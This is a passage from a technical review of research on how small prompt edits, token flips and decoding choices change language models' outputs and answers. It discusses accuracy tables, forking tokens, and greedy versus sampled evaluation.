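| Qwen3-8B, left to right | 91.66 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| LLaDA, one token per step | 77.64 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| LLaDA, all tokens above a confidence of 0.8 | 76.77 | 0.61 | 1.44 |
| LLaDA, two tokens per step | 74.28 | 1.01 | 3.18 |
| LLaDA, four tokens per step | 66.02 | 1.17 | 3.79 |

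Zhang and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose positions makes diffusion models more sensitive. The results support this when LLaDA fills in several tokens per step and so commits to each without knowing the others. The evidence is weak when it fills in one token per step. The best and worst prompts were then 12 problems apart for Qwen3 and 14 for LLaDA. Qwen3's higher accuracy also leaves less room for variation. If each answer were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy, Qwen3's standard deviation would be about a third smaller than LLaDA's, but it was only a fifth smaller.

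Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may also have come from 16-bit rounding. With the prompt unchanged, running LLaDA's one-token decoding on another type of graphics card changed its accuracy by up to 0.84 points, nearly as much as changing the prompt did. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the decoding with a confidence threshold of 0.8 in FP32, two types of card gave identical accuracy for every prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.61 to 0.35 points.

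This experiment is close to a test of prompt edits under greedy decoding, but it compares models mainly by accuracy. It also includes only one model of each type, so it can't separate the effect of diffusion from differences in training.

### Alignment training

Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It could reduce sensitivity by concentrating probability on one answer, which widens the margins, but it could also increase sensitivity if the model learns to respond more strongly to the exact wording of an instruction. Sternfeld and colleagues propose comparing the same model before and after such training, but they did not test this.

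Zhang and colleagues also tested LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional training on preferences between answers, which allows a limited comparison of this kind. The table shows how far apart the best and worst prompts were for each version when it filled in one token per step.

| Test | Prompts | LLaDA-8B-Instruct (points) | LLaDA-1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
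| MATH500, harder mathematics | 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| MBPP, programming | 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The gap was smaller after preference training on three tests and larger on the fourth. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the difference there is one problem. The prompts also differ by much more than a small edit, and only some include worked examples. LLaDA-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions before preference training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the larger step from a base model to an aligned one.

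### Separating the model from the test

A ranking of models may depend on the test as much as on the models. To check this, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, proposes changing the test while keeping the model fixed, then changing the model while keeping the test fixed. If a result changes only when the test does, it reflects the test rather than the models.

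Vera Zúñiga applied this check to a ring of tokens. Each sweep visits every position in random order and resamples its token from the model's probabilities given the neighbouring tokens. Two rings start with one token different and share the same random numbers and visiting order. Wherever their neighbourhoods match, they draw the same token, so every later difference comes from the original one. The growth rate of the number of differing tokens gives a Lyapunov exponent. Because a sweep rewrites the whole ring, this number can grow exponentially until differences fill the ring, whereas in ordinary generation it can rise by only one per step.

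Below a temperature of about 0.44, the ring froze and differences died out, but this transition was an artifact of the test. Vera Zúñiga measured it to three decimal places and for four months mistook it for a property of language models. In the frozen state, line breaks filled most of the ring. With Pythia-410M, a small model with public training checkpoints, the most common token took up 74 percent of the ring at a temperature of 0.02. Putting a single start-of-text token in front reduced this to 24 percent. Models trained to fill in masked words, for which this kind of resampling is the normal task, showed no transition.

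The model still had some effect, because GPT-2 Medium did not freeze in the same test, and its share was only 15 percent. But the single added token removed most of the difference between the two families. A researcher who tried only one version of the test could easily have reported a large family effect.

The exponent also failed as a way to compare models. It varied by only 0.051 across ten models from six families, and the models' ranking changed when Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with different random numbers. Changing the temperature and the number of neighbours produced values from 0.122 to 0.804. The exponent depended on the number of neighbours in the same way in 19 models, over a 70-fold range of sizes.

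The share of the ring taken up by its most common token gave a more consistent ranking of models than the speed at which a changed token spreads, which was not reliable. The order of the models was similar across repeated runs (correlation 0.848) and across six versions of the test (correlation 0.752). RWKV, an architecture without ordinary attention, had a much lower share than attention models trained on the same data. The tendency to fall into repetition therefore seems to be a real property of a model.

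Training did change the exponent when the test stayed the same. In Pythia-410M, it was −0.02 after 256 training steps, 0.07 after 512 and 0.19 after 1,000. From step 2,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.18, even as the model's predictions improved. The effect of changing a token therefore tended to fade at step 256 but to spread from step 512 onward.

Much of this change seems to come from the variety of tokens in the ring. After 256 training steps, the model at a temperature of 0.9 produced about as much variety as the finished model at 0.5, and their exponents were almost equal (0.187 and 0.183). Training may therefore matter mainly by changing the kind of text the model produces at a given temperature. The full transition is known only for Pythia, because Vera Zúñiga found no other public family with checkpoints from the right stage of training.

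The ring differs greatly from a greedy prompt-edit test because it uses sampling and keeps rewriting earlier tokens. When Vera Zúñiga changed a token during ordinary generation in three Pythia models, the difference persisted in all 32 trials with each model, so these trials don't show which model is more sensitive. Output divergence in *How Perturbations Propagate* also barely distinguishes the models. Changing the model under random token replacement moved it by at most 0.01, while changing the kind of edit moved it from 0.11 to 0.54.

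Jones's results are only partly stable across conditions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of settings that were chaotic ranged from 2.3 to 12.5 percent depending on the direction of the steering vector and the layer where it entered, so comparing such shares between models would tell us little. But Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than Qwen2.5-7B with all eight prompts. Qwen3-Coder's advantage over the other two main coding models also held across programming languages, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found the same order of models in all six conditions, although these covered only typing errors. There is thus some evidence for stable differences between particular models, but no consistent effect of size.

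| Study | Models | Perturbation | Decoding | Measure | Direction of the size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sternfeld and colleagues | Five coding models, 3B to 120B | One character, three characters or one token of the prompt | Temperature 0 | Changed test results | 120B model tended to be more vulnerable than the 3B model |
| *How Perturbations Propagate* | Four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, up to about 1.5B | Six kinds of text edit | Not stated | Edit distance between outputs | Almost none |
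| *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* | Four models, 7B to 9B | Typing errors | Not applicable to the attention measure | Diverted attention | Not tested |
| *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* | Fifteen models, 0.5B to 72B | Change in the fed-back vector | Soft-token loop | Damping and Lyapunov exponent | More damping in larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, with exceptions; 14B chaotic at more temperatures than 7B |
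| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and LLaDA-8B | Words or characters of the instruction | Deterministic | Variation in accuracy | Not tested |
| Vera Zúñiga | 19 models over a 70-fold range of sizes | One token in a ring | Sampling with shared random numbers | Growth of the number of differing tokens | None |

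## Whether a different continuation means a different answer

A token flip changes the text, but the meaning or the answer may stay the same. The answer is the part that a reader or a program uses, such as a label, a number or a choice between options. The paraphrasing loop that alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" changed only its wording. The meaning can change while the answer stays the same. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may reach the same number by different methods, and the simulated health-policy committee usually reached the same decision even after its debate had diverged.

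Sometimes the tokens, the meaning and the answer all change together. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 must identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972 (Robin Tunney). At token 34 of its greedy response, the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967, and it gave her as its final answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to a completely different set of final answers.

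Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure changes in text and in answers separately. They ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have fixed the output. They report the share of questions on which every run produced identical text and the share on which every run gave the same answer. The second share can't be lower than the first, because identical texts contain identical answers. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), between 1 and 7 percent of outputs differed as strings, but a model acting as judge found the outputs equivalent in more than 99 percent of cases. Those differences came from rounding at near ties, however, and a prompt edit may have a larger effect.

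### Changed answers that cancel out

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, January 2024) was an early study that measured changed answers. Most of its eleven tasks involve choosing a label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a comment is toxic or a film review is positive. Salinas and Morstatter tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 at temperature 0, and collected 11,000 predictions for each version of the prompt.

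Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's predictions, or about 5 percent. Accuracy fell only from 78.6 percent to 78.5 with the leading space and 78.4 with the trailing one, a net loss of about 11 and 22 correct predictions, respectively. Adding "Thank you" also changed many predictions and lowered accuracy to 78.0 percent. The Llama software strips spaces from the ends of a prompt, so adding them could not affect the Llama models. Larger Llama models seemed to change fewer answers in response to the other small edits.

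Accuracy barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an edit.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 3 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 12 |

The model gets 80 questions right before the edit and 79 after it, so accuracy falls by one point, although 14 answers have changed. If H answers go from right to wrong, B from wrong to right and W from one wrong answer to another, then out of N questions

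share of answers changed = (H + B + W) / N

change in accuracy = (B − H) / N

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates these quantities. As a control, it also repeats the unedited prompt and subtracts the share of answers that change between repeats from the share that change after an edit. If 14 percent of answers change after an edit and 4 percent change on a repeat, the edit accounts for 10 percentage points. ChatGPT's answers can vary at temperature 0 without any edit, so some of the 500 changes may not be due to the added space.

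Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled, the changes must have fallen mostly on questions that the model got right much less often than usual, as we would expect if it was nearly undecided on them. If the space had changed 500 predictions at random, about 393 would have gone from right to wrong and at most 107 from wrong to right. The net loss would have been at least 286 predictions, or 2.6 points, many times the observed loss.

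*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests small changes to French inputs and finds that the answers that went from right to wrong were mostly those where the top two candidates had been close in probability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds the same link between close probabilities and changed answers when it reorders the options of multiple-choice questions, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

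People's uncertainty is a much poorer guide to how much a model's answers will vary. Salinas and Morstatter took online comments that at least 100 people had rated for toxicity, and compared disagreement among the raters with how much each model's answers varied. For the small edits, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.15. A model can thus be nearly tied between answers to a question that people find easy.

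### Newer models and less harmless edits

The cancellation still occurs in newer models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put strings of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, then compared the shares that were correct. Their instability measure is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. If one question goes from 90 to 40 percent correct and another from 30 to 80, average accuracy stays at 60 percent, but the instability is 50 points. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, corrected for the noise from taking only 20 samples.

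| Model | Accuracy without extra text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change overall, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Accuracy fell on different questions for different models, and the correlation between their changes averaged 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

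The extra text was usually 10,000 tokens long, much more than a small edit, although ten tokens were enough to produce some instability. Zhang and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so they measured shifts in probability rather than changes in greedy output. Two of their findings are still relevant to greedy decoding. When they told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A longer answer gives two greedy runs more chances to diverge in wording, so reasoning could make a model's answers more stable even while making its text more sensitive. Training after the base model stage made answers less stable. Instability was 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 in the finished one, and the finished version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was also less stable than its base.

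In *perturber*, Tran (2026) reports the same effect from a milder edit, found while testing a software library for altering prompts. Replacing words with others that people easily confuse with them left accuracy almost unchanged in every model but changed around fifty answers in each. The models ranked fixed answer options and generated no text, so the answers could change without a chain of diverging tokens.

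Changes from right to wrong answers are not always offset by changes from wrong to right. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), the same kind of edit changed about 19.5 percent of answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to individual words lowered accuracy about as much for Claude Opus 4.5 as for open-weight models.

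*Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tests three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, has the clearest result under greedy decoding. Reformatting the numbers in a problem without changing its meaning flipped 63.1 percent of Mistral-7B's answers. Adding a space changed only 5 percent of ChatGPT's answers, so the share of changed answers depends heavily on the edit, the task and the model.

### Forking tokens

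Between a token flip and a changed answer there may be hundreds of further tokens, and most flips could be harmless. Bigelow and colleagues looked for forking tokens, single tokens whose replacement by a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes. They first had GPT-3.5 write a greedy response. At every position in it, they then tried each token that had a probability of at least 5 percent, up to a limit of ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This gives a distribution of outcomes at each position t,

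o_t = Σ_w p(w) · o_{t,w}

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after it.

To find sudden shifts, they measured how far o_t had moved from the distribution at the start of the response and plotted it against position. They then used a statistical model to fit the curve with straight segments, allowing for abrupt breaks between them. They accepted a break only if the evidence favoured at least one break over none by more than nine to one. The method used about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only about 30 questions per task.

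| Task | Responses with a sudden shift | Average chance of avoiding every fork |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip, tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter, joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
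| StoryCloze, writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 questions, a figure of 30 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the differences between AQuA, GSM8K and HotpotQA could easily be sampling noise. The difference between LastLetter and CoinFlip is much clearer.

The last column estimates how likely a randomly sampled response is to finish without picking a token that greatly changes the outcomes. Small risks at each token add up, as they do for token flips. CoinFlip scores low on this measure despite having no sudden shifts, because the measure also counts unlikely alternatives, which hardly affect the average outcome at a position. Greedy decoding never picks those alternatives on the original prompt, but a prompt edit could make one of them the most likely token.

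Some forks were at words that obviously matter. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote down a formula that gives the correct 8.9 m/s², then stated the result as 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The token "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent, a logit gap of about 0.62. That gap is roughly ten times the typical shift from 16-bit rounding, but well below the average shift Liu and Chu measured when they reworded questions. Rewording the question might therefore easily change this answer, though rounding seldom would. Other forks were at tokens that look trivial. In one mathematics problem, the likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

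In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this variation was real and how much was sampling noise. If the true share of an answer is one half, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of about 9 points, enough to make a flat curve look jagged. They took 200 samples per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of them. The curves became smooth nearly everywhere, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. The distance between independent estimates also shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the remaining variation is sampling noise.

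They used this regularity to reduce the computation the method needs. Their program first finds the abrupt changes, then averages the estimates at neighbouring positions between them, giving nearer positions more weight. With this smoothing, 30 samples at every fourth token gave estimates about as accurate as 100 samples without it. At the largest forks, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones.

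Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues described GPT-3.5's changes of outcome as more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. *Forking Fast* supports the existence of sudden shifts but attributes most of the smaller fluctuations to sampling noise. At most positions, then, replacing a token with a likely alternative barely changes the distribution of answers, even if it changes the wording that follows. The evidence covers two 8-billion-parameter models and fairly short responses. Both studies also sampled the continuations at random, so they show how a token changes the odds of each answer, not which answer greedy decoding would reach after it.

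### Instability as a sign of a wrong answer

Resampling is expensive even with smoothing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tried to predict wrong answers from a single response, using only the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Their instability signal is

I_t = D_t + H_t

where D_t measures how much the next-token distribution differs from the one a step earlier, and H_t is its entropy, which is high when several tokens share the probability. The score for a response is the highest value that I_t reaches.

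Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding on 300 school mathematics problems and compared each wrong answer with each right one. The wrong answer had the higher score in 68 percent of pairs for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 66 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The Llama figure was 74 percent when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Longer responses have more chances to reach a high peak, but the score still had some predictive value when they used only the first 50 tokens (61 percent for Qwen and 67 percent for Llama).

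The timing of the peak also seemed to matter. In a separate run of 100 problems, the Llama model was right 46 percent of the time when the peak came in the first quarter of the response, and 14 percent when it came in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early disturbance leaves the model time to recover. But only 14 responses had a late peak, and two of those were correct. The model got about 38 percent of the problems right in this run, compared with 12 percent in the main test, so the two results may not be comparable.

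Most of the signal's predictive value depends on entropy. With D_t alone, the result for the Llama model was 52 percent, close to guessing. This is expected, since consecutive steps predict different words and the distribution therefore changes greatly even in steady text. The experiment is thus better evidence that uncertainty predicts errors than that instability does. It also didn't change the prompt, so it doesn't show that answers with a high score are more sensitive to edits.

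A steady response can also be wrong. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the relation was reversed, with higher scores tending to go with correct answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to confident errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording would appear perfectly robust on a test that only counted flips.

### What one greedy run can show

A greedy run shows how a model answers one wording of a question. Testers can learn more by trying other wordings or by sampling several answers to the same wording, but the two methods reveal different things. Two questions that the model answers immediately, without reasoning first, illustrate the difference.

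| | Chance of the right answer, wording A | Chance of the right answer, wording B | Greedy answer, wording A | Greedy answer, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 55% | 45% | Right | Wrong |
| Question 2 | 95% | 5% | Right | Wrong |

Greedy runs on both wordings give the same results for the two questions, so they can't tell them apart. Sampling from wording A would show that the model is nearly undecided on question 1, but it would give almost no sign that the wording decides the answer to question 2. Only several samples from each of several wordings distinguish the two cases. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) instead uses greedy runs over several prompt variants, which need less compute. It tests every variant on the same 500 examples, so that differences between examples can't be mistaken for effects of wording.

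Combining the answers from several wordings can raise accuracy slightly. When Salinas and Morstatter took a majority vote across their small edits, ChatGPT's accuracy was 78.7 percent, barely above the 78.6 percent for the unedited prompt. A vote across different output formats reached 79.9 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for the best single format. Very similar wordings probably share most of their errors, so a vote among them corrects few.

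In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues make the broadest case against relying on greedy runs. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over answers, and that a single deterministic output hides both abilities and failures. They tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks, using the original items and paraphrased, lightly altered and deliberately confusing versions of them. Their robustness ratio is the average accuracy on the changed versions divided by the accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, it was between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with sampling. Most other models also had higher ratios with sampling.

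However, the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the greedy result came from one run, so the vote may account for part of the gain. Voting should not help if the model immediately gives its label as a single token, because the most common label among many samples is then the most probable one, which greedy decoding already picks. The prompts asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which makes such large gains hard to explain. Some reported figures also conflict. The range given for one Llama model is 0.89 to 0.96, but its individual results include 0.80 and 0.86.

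The argument is stronger for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1 percent of sampled requests, a greedy run may never produce one, but 100 samples have a 63 percent chance of including at least one harmful reply. Greedy decoding can also overstate failures, because it can trap a model in endless repetition. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which repeated itself without finishing. Jaca and colleagues based their case for chaos on greedy runs of a model from the same family.

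The argument for deterministic runs is that they show what caused a change. If a developer alters one word of a prompt and the output changes, the word was responsible, and one run of each version is enough to show it. Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility a bedrock of scientific progress. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic runs are indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that worked before. But they object to making determinism the standard for evaluation and everyday use.

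These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Thinking Machines Lab's method makes the arithmetic repeatable without requiring greedy decoding. A tester can sample many answers to see their distribution, record the random seeds, and reproduce each answer exactly.

Some models can't be tested at temperature 0. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) evaluates eleven of its twelve models at that setting, but uses 1.0 for GPT-5.4 because of restrictions in OpenAI's interface.
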